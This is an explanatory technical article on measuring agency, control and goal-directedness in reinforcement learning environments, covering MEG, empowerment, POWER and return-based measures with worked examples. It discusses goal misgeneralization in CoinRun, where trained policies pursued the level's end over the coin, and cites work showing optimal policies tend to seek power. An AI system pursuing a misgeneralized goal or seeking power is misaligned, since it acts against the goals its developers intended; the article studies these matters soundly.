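# Measuring agency in reinforcement learning environments and separating it from measurement artefacts

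## What is measured when an environment or a policy is called agentic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. It tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Textbooks call the program an "agent" by convention, which leaves open whether it pursues anything and whether its environment gives it anything worth pursuing. Researchers have proposed numerical measures for both questions.

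Agency has no settled definition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal" and argues that any measurement of it is relative to a chosen frame of reference. Friston and Constant (2026) note that prevailing definitions rely on autonomy and goal-directedness. They prefer a minimal notion, which requires action to be grounded in beliefs and desires, coherent with a model of the world, and traceable to internal states. The measures in use are narrower than these definitions. Each assigns a number to one particular mathematical object, and readers need to know which object it is to interpret a reported score.

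### Markov decision processes

Most of the measures assume a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the learner cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors and the computation of its reward therefore belong to the environment.

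A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When a policy runs from a starting state to an end, the discounted rewards along the way add up to the return:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The nearer γ comes to 1, the more nearly later rewards count in full.

The two-step example is a very small MDP that illustrates the parts of an MDP. In the start state, action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Action B gives 0 and leads to a second state, where A gives 3, B gives 0, and both end the run. The discount factor is 0.9. A policy that chooses B and then A gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, the best available. A policy that always takes the larger immediate reward chooses A at the start and gets 1. A policy that flips a fair coin in each state chooses A at the start half the time and gets 1. Otherwise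 it reaches the second state, where its expected reward is 1.5, or 1.35 after discounting. Its expected return is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.35 = 1.175.

The optimal action value, written Q\*, is the expected return from taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here R is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions available in s′. In the start state of the example, A has an optimal value of 1 and B has 2.7, although B gives no immediate reward. In the second state the values are 3 and 0. Always choosing the larger immediate reward is optimal in simpler tasks, where an action affects only the reward that immediately follows it, but in the two-step example it gives a value 1.7 below the optimum.

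### Three objects that can carry a score

An MDP with a policy running in it contains three things that a researcher might call agentic. One is the environment without its rewards, which consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), an empirical study of reinforcement learning environments, defines an environment this way, as where the learner is and what it can do, "independent of what it should do". Control is a property of the environment in this sense. It is high when different actions lead to different states, and low when the learner's actions make little difference to what happens.

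A designer then adds a reward function, which Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat as the representation of the learner's goal. Together with the transitions and the discount factor, the rewards determine how much each choice matters and how far ahead a policy has to look. Standard reward functions, which ignore earlier history, cannot express every goal. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that every finite environment has some division of policies into good and bad that no such function can reproduce. A score for a reward function therefore covers only goals that rewards can express.

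Finally, measures of goal-directedness apply to the learned policy. Roughly, they give a high score to behaviour that an observer can predict well by assuming that the policy pursues a goal.

A high score on one of these objects does not imply a high score on the others. Setting every reward in the two-step example to zero leaves the actions' control unchanged, since A still ends the run and B still leads to the second state, each with certainty. But every policy then returns 0, so no choice matters. Large rewards don't imply meaningful choices either. Sutton and Barto's chapter includes a five-by-five grid with a cell where all four directions give a reward of 10 and lead to the same destination. For a learner that moves at random, this is the most valuable cell on the grid, at 8.8 with γ = 0.9, even though the choice made there has no effect.

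With the original rewards restored, a policy needs foresight to get the best return, because it must pass up the immediate reward of 1. The coin-flipping policy has no foresight. Like any uniformly random policy, it scores exactly zero on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than uniform chance does.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MEG, gives an example of the reverse case. A mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese to its left or right, sees which side the cheese is on, and always moves towards it. This policy gets the highest MEG that a single two-way choice allows, about 0.69 in natural-logarithm units. Yet the task requires no looking ahead, because it ends after one move.

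In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency, including the freedom to choose between options, the influence of the choice on the world, and adaptation, meaning that behaviour changes when its consequences change. They observe that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, pursues its aim more coherently than humans do but has far fewer options. Freedom and influence depend largely on the environment, while adaptation is a property of the policy. A single "agency score" that adds these dimensions together can be high even when one of them is zero.

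### Agency and performance

Return measures performance and is an unreliable proxy for agency, even though a policy that earns a high return presumably does so on purpose. The clearest evidence for this comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The policies still crossed the levels competently to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin, so their reward fell.

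The effect appeared consistently across several training runs, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication, but it is less clear how much one can conclude about the policy's goal. Langosco and colleagues formally define the failure as low test reward combined with behaviour that is more probable under a model of goal-seeking than under a model of fixed responses. They computed both models only in a small gridworld. For CoinRun, the goal is a hypothesis about the behaviour, though follow-up experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". The trained policies also missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated a policy blind to it would, so "ignores the coin" is a little too strong. The case for separating performance from agency still holds, because the policies were clearly able to reach the end of the level.

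A high return also doesn't identify the goal. On the training levels, "fetch the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" produce the same runs and the same reward, and only a change to the levels distinguishes them. Experimental psychologists use a similar manipulation on animals. Abel and Ho describe a version in which a rat has learned where to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. It is evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old spot, whereas continuing to go there looks more like a habit.

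Return also depends on skill, which weakens its link to agency. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) argues that task performance reflects capability more than goal-directedness. It compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities in full, so a model that makes full use of limited abilities can count as fully goal-directed on a task it solves badly.

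The other is direction, meaning whether a policy does well or badly. In the two-step example, the policy that always takes the larger immediate reward is consistent but earns 1, less than the coin-flipper's 1.175. A policy that chooses B twice earns 0, the worst possible return, yet MEG rates it as goal-directed as the policy that earns 2.7. MacDermott and colleagues defend this property on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's result is an accident, and hitting the minimum every time is no more accidental than hitting the maximum. They add that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random.

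### The intentional stance and the word "agent"

Saying that the CoinRun policy pursues the end of the level is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses examples from Dennett, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Newtonian physics directly predicts the stone's parabolic path, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain that path. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

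Their game-playing example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "It wants to win at Go" is short and lets an observer predict a good deal of its behaviour. On this view, an observer may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps prediction, whether or not anything inside the system resembles a plan.

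Not everyone accepts that this amounts to agency. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recounts a long disagreement in which some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say that such devices only behave, in some ways, as if they were. The "as-if" approach studies these simple systems without settling the dispute. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), doubts that optimal behaviour for some task can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are in general many ways to interpret one system as an agent. If that doubt is right, a goal-directedness score ranks descriptions of a system by their usefulness rather than sorting systems into two natural kinds.

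In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Alex Turner says he would call a trained network a policy until someone has found out how it works and has specific reason to think it agentic. Calling it an agent before then assumes what has yet to be shown. He points out that the term “agent” was in use by 1995, before deep learning, so it cannot have been based on any finding about what modern training produces. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning does help produce goal pursuit, but he considers most of the evidence he lists weak.

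Some commenters on the post objected that the term is too entrenched to fight. A stronger objection was that AlphaZero chooses moves using a tree search as well as a network, so "policy" could mean either the network or the whole system. Another commenter agreed that "policy" is the more appropriate word, but argued that reinforcement learning still tends to produce systems that seem more agentic, because sparse rewards leave training more room to produce internal goals than a purely predictive objective does. Butlin (2023) also defends the connection between reinforcement learning and agency in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, arguing that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency and that those that search forward with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for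 reasons. Butlin may well be right about minimal agency, but "policy" is still the better word for measurement, because a label that already grants agency assumes what the measurement is supposed to test.

### The no-control twin and the meaning of a low score

Any measure of agentic structure needs a case where the correct value is zero by construction. For the two-step example, this case is the no-control twin, which has the same states, rewards and discount factor, but its outcomes are random and don't depend on the action. In the start state, the run either ends with a reward of 1 or moves to the second state with a reward of 0, each with probability one half. In the second state, the reward is 3 or 0 with equal probability, and the run ends.

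| Policy | Expected return, two-step example | Expected return, no-control twin |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A (optimal) | 2.7 | 1.175 |
| A at the start (larger immediate reward) | 1 | 1.175 |
| Fair coin in each state | 1.175 | 1.175 |
| B, then B | 0 | 1.175 |

Under the coin-flipping policy, the two environments produce states and rewards with identical statistics. They differ only in how actions pair with outcomes, so a measure that leaves out actions cannot distinguish them from such data. MEG gives the right result for the twin, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy has zero goal-directedness towards anything its decisions cannot affect.

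Nobody knows in advance whether an unfamiliar environment or policy has the structure being measured, so a low score has three possible explanations. The first is that the structure may be absent, as it is in the twin, where there is no control to find regardless of the data or skill available.

Or the data may be too weak. Suppose the only record of the original two-step example comes from a policy that chooses B at the start once in twenty runs on average. After 20 runs there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that the second state has never come up. The record then contains only action A and a reward of 1, so it gives no evidence that waiting in the same environment yields 2.7.

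The remaining possibility is that the formula itself lowers the score. The maximum MEG score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each. A perfect policy for the mouse's single choice scores 0.69, while a policy that makes ten successive two-way choices, each the only optimal one, scores 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance, and longer tasks supply more evidence. A researcher who read the raw scores as degrees of agency would conclude that the mouse is a tenth as goal-directed as the second policy, and observing the mouse for another thousand runs would not change its score.

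## How much control does an environment give?

Information theory measures control by treating the environment as a communication channel, with an action as the input and a later state as the output. The amount of control is how much an observer could infer about the action from the state alone.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a random variable X is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

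$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, here for an action A and the next state S′:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

In the start state of the two-step example, the coin-flipping policy is equally likely to end the run or move to the second state, so the next state has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the action and the next state is 1 bit. In the no-control twin, the next state is just as uncertain, but knowing the action removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0.

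A policy that always chooses A would also give 0 bits in the original example, because its action never varies. The channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions can produce, is a property of the environment rather than the policy.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this capacity as a measure of control in 2005 and named it empowerment. For a sequence of n actions starting in state s, it is

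$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s)$$

where Sₙ is the state after the last action. The formula contains no reward and no particular policy. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, point out that the maximum makes empowerment a property of the state alone, whatever the learner actually does there.

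The channel also has to be causal. In *Empowerment*, a review of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) require the probabilities of what happens when someone sets the action, because a log of past behaviour can contain correlations that come from a common cause. Suppose a learner in the no-control twin could predict each random outcome and always pressed A before an ending and B otherwise. The log would show 1 bit of mutual information between action and outcome, even though the learner controlled nothing.

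In a deterministic environment the calculation reduces to counting. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). That entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, which gives

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2(\text{number of states reachable in } n \text{ steps})$$

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv first illustrated empowerment with a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent has five actions (four moves and waiting). Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where it can reach 46. There are 3,125 possible action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell.

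In the start state of the two-step example, the agent can reach two different states in one step, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In the second state, both actions end the run. If all endings count as a single state, empowerment there is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though 3 units of reward depend on the choice. The no-control twin scores 0 bits in both states because its actions make no difference. The original scores 0 in the second state only because the definition of "state" leaves out the effect of the choice. Counting the endings as separate states raises the original's score there to 1 bit and leaves the twin's at 0.

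### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting no longer works once actions have random effects, because two actions may lead to overlapping sets of states. The standard method for discrete channels is then an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. It searches for the best distribution over actions.

1. Give every action (or every n-step sequence) the same probability. None may start at zero, because the later steps only multiply probabilities and can't revive a zero.
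2. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes under the current distribution:

$$d_a = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\,\ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'\mid b)}$$

3. Multiply each action's probability by exp(dₐ) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with distinctive outcomes gain weight.
4. Recalculate dₐ and take its average over the new distribution as the estimate of empowerment. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate stops changing.

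The exponential in step 3 requires natural logarithms, so the estimate is in nats and has to be divided by ln 2 (about 0.693) to give bits.

Suppose that in the start state A always ends the run, while B reaches the second state half the time and ends the run the other half. With equal probabilities, dₐ is 0.288 for A and 0.144 for B, an average of 0.216 nats, or 0.311 bits. The first update moves the probabilities to 0.536 for A and 0.464 for B, and the estimate rises to 0.317 bits. The algorithm converges to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, where both actions have the same dₐ and empowerment is 0.322 bits.

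The true capacity lies between the average and the largest dₐ, so the gap between them bounds the error. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, used such a bound to compute empowerment to within 10⁻⁸ nats in 50,000 randomly generated one-step states. Each state had eight actions and five outcomes, so empowerment could reach 2.32 bits without noise, but it averaged 0.585 bits.

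### Horizon, noise and feedback

The researcher chooses the number of steps n, and this choice can change the ranking of states as well as their scores. With one step, the scores on the maze map depend only on the walls next to the learner. With 100 steps, the learner can reach all 100 cells from any starting point, so the score is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and no longer distinguishes a dead end from a crossroads. Schneider and colleagues found the same flattening in a gridworld at 32 steps. If n is too small, a movable box adds nothing to the score of a learner that cannot reach it within n steps.

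A longer horizon can also lower the score. In the two-step example, two-step empowerment in the start state is 0 bits if all endings are treated as one state, because every run has ended by then. With three separate endings, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes earlier work that recovered several existing definitions of control by changing the length of the action and observation sequences and the delay between them. The paper treats these definitions as generalisations of one objective, but for measurement they are different quantities, so a reported score means little without its horizon.

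Schneider and colleagues propose discounted empowerment, which adds up the scores for all horizons with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step. This removes the need to choose n, but λ now determines how much long horizons count. The sum is not the capacity of any single channel, so its units are hard to interpret.

Noise lowers empowerment quickly. Suppose each action in the start state "slips" with probability e and has the other action's effect. Empowerment is then 1 minus the entropy of the slip:

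$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

A slip rate of 10% leaves 0.53 bits of empowerment, 25% leaves 0.19, and 50% leaves none, which makes the example equivalent to the no-control twin. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint, reports a similar collapse in a small ring-shaped world with a horizon of two steps. The range of feasible actions in that world shrank as noise rose and repairs required more resources, so noise alone didn't cause the fall in empowerment.

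The score also depends on what the learner can sense, even when the environment's dynamics stay the same. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle that the learner can push. If the learner can't perceive the box, five-step empowerment is the same everywhere. If it can, empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places.

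Most empowerment calculations are open-loop, meaning they fix the whole action sequence in advance, so they can miss control that depends on reacting to observations. Suppose a coin toss before the first choice in the two-step example decides whether the effects of A and B are swapped. A learner that sees the coin before acting has 1 bit of control over where it ends up. A learner that commits to its action before the toss, or never sees the coin, has 0 bits, and an analyst who pools the data without recording the coin will also calculate 0 bits.

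Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but offered this as a hypothesis. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead let each action depend on everything observed so far and count its influence on the whole series of states:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

The maximum is over all policies that can use the history. The result is never lower than the open-loop score for the final state. In the two-step example with a single ending, it is 1 bit over two steps instead of 0, because the series of states records whether the run ended early.

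### POWER: control over a range of goals

Empowerment treats all distinguishable states alike. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, start from a different idea, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, draws many reward functions at random and averages how well an optimal policy could do on each:

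$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V\*, the optimal value, is the expected return from s under the best policy for reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in s, which the learner can't influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Rewards are assigned to states, and the learner keeps receiving the final state's reward after a run ends.

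Turner and colleagues consider a case where each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1. A state with no way out has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the learner can either stay or move to another state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws. The following values for the two-step example use the same reward distribution, with γ = 0.9.

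| Measure | Start state | Second state | Either state of the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment, one shared ending | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One-step empowerment, separate endings | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two-step empowerment, separate endings | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| POWER, one shared ending | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| POWER, separate endings | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With these rewards, POWER is 0.5 rather than zero when the agent has no control, so a value of 0.5 does not indicate moderate control. When the endings are merged, neither POWER nor empowerment reflects the choice available in the second state.

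Noise reduces empowerment proportionally more than it reduces POWER's margin over its no-control value. With separate endings, a 25% slip rate in the second state cuts empowerment by 81%, from 1 bit to 0.19, but only halves POWER's margin, from 0.167 to 0.083. At a 40% slip rate, empowerment falls by 97% and POWER's margin by 80%. Choices can therefore still have a noticeable effect on expected reward when empowerment is very low.

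Long horizons also make POWER more similar across states. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

Empowerment does not account for whether anyone would want the states it counts. In an example from a preprint by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can set up a person's controls in two ways. In one, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, but cannot reach any of four goals. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can go to any goal. The first arrangement allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. The second allows only 13, or 3.70 bits, because the person can go to one of four goals at one of three times, or stay put. Empowerment is therefore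 far higher for the useless arrangement than for the useful one. The preprint states that the AI model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations, but anyone can check this example by counting.

POWER can have the same problem. The switches have 128 possible settings, while the person in the second arrangement has five possible positions. If every state has its own random reward, POWER approaches 0.99 for the switches and 0.83 for the goals as γ approaches 1, which is the same ranking. Drawing rewards only for the four goals reverses it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the reward distribution and note that some distributions give the highest POWER to a state with no way out. Their main results concern what holds for most distributions.

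Measuring POWER thus requires choosing which goals matter, and measuring empowerment requires choosing which differences between states matter. For example, the switch arrangement would have 0 bits of empowerment if the sensor registered only the four goals. POWER also requires an optimal policy for every reward function sampled, so in its basic form it describes what a perfect learner could achieve, not what a trained one can.

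Even without irrelevant switches, control does not always match the ability to reach goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a score based on how reliably a person could attain each goal. In 50,000 random states, they found an average rank correlation of only 0.58, even though every outcome was a possible goal, which favours agreement.

### Control as opportunity

In the start state of the two-step example, empowerment is 1 bit whether the policy is optimal, flips a coin or always picks A. Control is only an opportunity for agency, so one can object that measures of control don't belong among measures of agency. MacDermott and colleagues list channel capacity and power in MDPs as measures of influence, but consider adaptation the most important feature of a goal-directed system. On that view, there is very little agency in a high-control environment if the policy never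 responds to consequences.

The objection is right about policies, but it doesn't show a fault in the measures. They can only describe the opportunity an environment offers, since the environment is the same whichever policy runs in it. It is a mistake to report the score as if it described the learner. The preprint *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) comes close to this mistake by defining an agent partly through empowerment. Under that definition, the agent tries to increase its empowerment, which can only be checked by studying its behaviour. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on weak formal grounds.

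Some control is still necessary for goal-directedness as MEG measures it, because a policy has zero MEG towards anything its decisions cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that influence might set an upper limit on goal-directedness more generally, but leave this as a question for research. A control score of zero rules out positive MEG only if the measured states include everything a goal could concern. The shared ending in the two-step example does not meet this condition, since it scores 0 bits even though a policy could still pursue the 3 units of reward.

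### Computing empowerment in large environments

The exact methods quickly require too much computation as sequences get longer. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps, nearly 10 million over ten, and about 2 × 10²² over 32. In deterministic environments, a search can list the reachable states without trying every sequence, but Blahut–Arimoto needs the outcome probabilities for every sequence. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes Blahut–Arimoto as too slow to use on a robot while the robot is running. One early shortcut, which Salge and colleagues describe, keeps only the short sequences that contribute most and extends those. This allows longer horizons but leaves out some options.

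For systems with continuous states and actions, such as robots, recent work replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calculates how sensitive the future state is to each small change in the actions, selects the components of the state that count, and adds sensor noise. The result is a set of independent channels with strengths σᵢ, and capacity is

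$$C = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,p_i}{N}\right)$$

where N is the noise variance and pᵢ is the share of a fixed action budget that goes to channel i. A procedure called water-filling finds the best shares. It spends most on the strongest channels and nothing on those too weak to be worth using. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) performs this calculation along each candidate course of action while a controller is choosing between them. Because the approximation is linear, it holds only near the path on which the method computes it and can miss options that require a large change of course.

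Continuous scores also lack a natural scale. Without noise, a continuous action can carry unlimited information, so the researcher has to add noise. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that, for an otherwise deterministic system, changing the size of the added noise shifts every state's score by the same amount, so the ranking of states stays the same, at least when the noise is small. For example, halving the standard deviation of the noise adds 1 bit per dimension to every score, even though the environment is unchanged.

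When the dynamics are unknown or the observations are images, researchers train neural networks to estimate the information. One family of methods, which goes back to Mohamed and Rezende in 2015, trains a network to guess the actions from the resulting state. The better it guesses, the higher the estimate:

$$I(A;S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S')\right]$$

Here q is the probability that the network assigns to the action actually taken. Other methods replace capacity with something easier to compute. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite two examples. Du and colleagues (2020) use the diversity of reachable final states, and Myers and colleagues (2024) learn compact representations of the future to estimate how much a person's actions influence it. Both aim to build assistants that preserve a person's options, and a rough ranking may be enough for that.

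Measurement is more demanding because the inequality above gives only a lower bound, so a badly trained network produces a low score even in an environment that gives the agent plenty of control. Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by computing empowerment in a gridworld simple enough for counting or the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, although some of their policies learned from images.

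## How much do the choices matter, and how far ahead must they look?

Empowerment is calculated without rewards, so it cannot measure how much the learner's choices matter. A reward function can make choices matter a great deal without requiring any foresight, so the need for foresight must be measured separately.

### Return spread

The most direct way to find out whether choices matter is to draw many policies at random, work out the expected return J of each, and calculate how much these returns vary. The return spread is their standard deviation:

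$$\text{return spread} = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}\left[J(\pi)\right]}$$

The two-step example has four deterministic policies. Their returns are 2.7, 1, 1 and 0, so the spread is 0.97. In the no-control twin, all policies have the same return, so the spread is 0.

The result depends on how the researcher draws the policies. Suppose each policy instead chooses A with some probability in each state, and the researcher draws those probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. Most policies then mix actions and get middling returns, and the spread in the same environment is only 0.46.

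It also matters that J is an expected return, because single runs in the twin return 0, 1 or 2.7 by chance. An analyst who ran each policy once would find a spread of about 0.97, although the true spread is 0. Averaging 20 runs per policy reduces this false spread to 0.22.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, examined the whole distribution of returns in a toy world. An agent moves along a row of 21 cells containing 0s and 1s, which change at each step according to a fixed rule, and it earns more when there are 1s nearby. Hernández-Orallo ran 1,900 randomly generated programs for 300 steps under each of four rules. Average rewards ranged from 0.01 to 0.99 under one rule and from 0.01 to 0.54 under another. In a further 100 runs, the agent chose every action at random, and rewards clustered tightly under all four rules because luck mostly averages out over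 300 steps. Return spread must therefore be measured with random policies, each followed consistently, rather than with random actions.

The same work defines difficulty as the number of policies one must draw, with simple policies more likely to be drawn, for a 50% chance of finding one close to the best. Under one rule, finding a policy whose score was within a quarter of the average-to-best gap from the best score took about 9 draws in a sample of 1,900 policies, but about 470 in a sample of 9,500. The larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the target, and any score measured relative to the best known policy has this weakness.

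In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) applied the idea to five standard control tasks. They generated 10,000 small neural networks with random weights for each of three designs and tested each network for 20 episodes without training. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks solved the task.

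In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, nearly all randomly sampled networks got the lowest possible score of −200. The 99.9th percentile score was −200 when the neurons had an additional constant input and between −144 and −150 when they did not. The choices in MountainCar matter, because good policies exist, but these policies are so rare that a random sample shows little spread in scores. Oller and colleagues chose to publish the distributions rather than reduce them to a single score.

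### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, separate the effect of the policy from luck by using mutual information. If Θ is the randomly drawn policy and G the return of a run, policy information capacity is

$$I(G;\Theta) = H(G) - H(G\mid\Theta)$$

The return has an entropy of 1.5 bits across the four fixed policies of the two-step example. Knowing the policy removes all of this uncertainty, so the capacity is 1.5 bits. The twin's return has the same entropy, but knowing the policy doesn't reduce it, so the capacity is 0. Furuta and colleagues describe the measure as a kind of empowerment over rewards, although it uses a fixed distribution of policies, whereas empowerment takes a maximum over distributions.

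The capacity depends only on whether returns differ, not by how much, so changing the reward of 3 to 300 would leave it at 1.5 bits. A variant, policy-optimal information capacity, replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable that is more likely to be "yes" the closer the return is to the best. This variant can reach 0.81 bits in the two-step example.

Furuta and colleagues tested both on 12 control tasks, using 56,000 untrained networks and 1,000 runs of each network per task. They compared the scores with how well a range of trained algorithms did on each task. The variant had a correlation of 0.81 with trained performance, against 0.37 for the variance of returns. With only 12 tasks, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.43 to 0.94 and −0.26 to 0.78, so the variant's advantage is uncertain. The comparison also concerns how easy a task is to learn rather than how much its choices matter. Furuta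 and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their measures is that they depend on the distribution of policies.

### Advantage gap and greedy shortfall

Return spread describes the environment as a whole, whereas the advantage gap describes a single state. It is the difference in optimal action value between the best action a₁ and the second-best action a₂:

$$\text{gap}(s) = Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2)$$

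In the two-step example, the gap is 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 at the start and 3 in the second state. In the twin, it is 0 in both states.

The gap is the smallest loss in return that a mistake can cause, assuming optimal play afterwards. With two actions, as here, it is the exact loss, so the gaps also show how much random actions would reduce the return. If the optimal policy chose at random one time in ten, half of those choices would be wrong, and its expected return would fall from 2.7 to 2.49.

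The gap can be misleading when actions tie for best. If the second state had a third action, C, that also gave a reward of 3, the gap there would fall to 0, although choosing B would still lose 3 units. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses a version that compares the best value with the highest value among actions that are not tied for best, which would keep the gap at 3. When all actions tie, as in the twin, there is no such action, so the researcher has to set the gap to 0 by convention.

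A large gap does not imply that a policy needs foresight. The simplest measure of foresight is the greedy shortfall, which is the optimal return minus the return of a policy that always takes the action with the largest expected immediate reward. The shortfall is 1.7 in the two-step example, where the greedy policy does worse than flipping a coin.

The greedy shortfall is 0 for the mouse that sees which side the cheese is on, although it misses the cheese if it goes the wrong way. The shortfall is also 0 in the twin, because all policies do equally well there. A shortfall of 0 therefore needs to be read alongside the gap. If the gap is large, the agent can choose well by considering only the next reward, whereas a gap of 0 means that its choices make no difference.

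When an environment gives no reward until the end of a run, the available actions at every earlier step have the same immediate reward, so the greedy shortfall depends on how the researcher breaks ties.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far ahead a learner has to search when it can also learn from random play. Their measure is based on a simple procedure called Greedy Over Random Policy:

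1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the run ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move to the next state and repeat.

With A actions and runs of T steps, the procedure takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as T²Aᴴ, where

$$H = k + \log_A m$$

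The effective horizon is the smallest H at which the procedure finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

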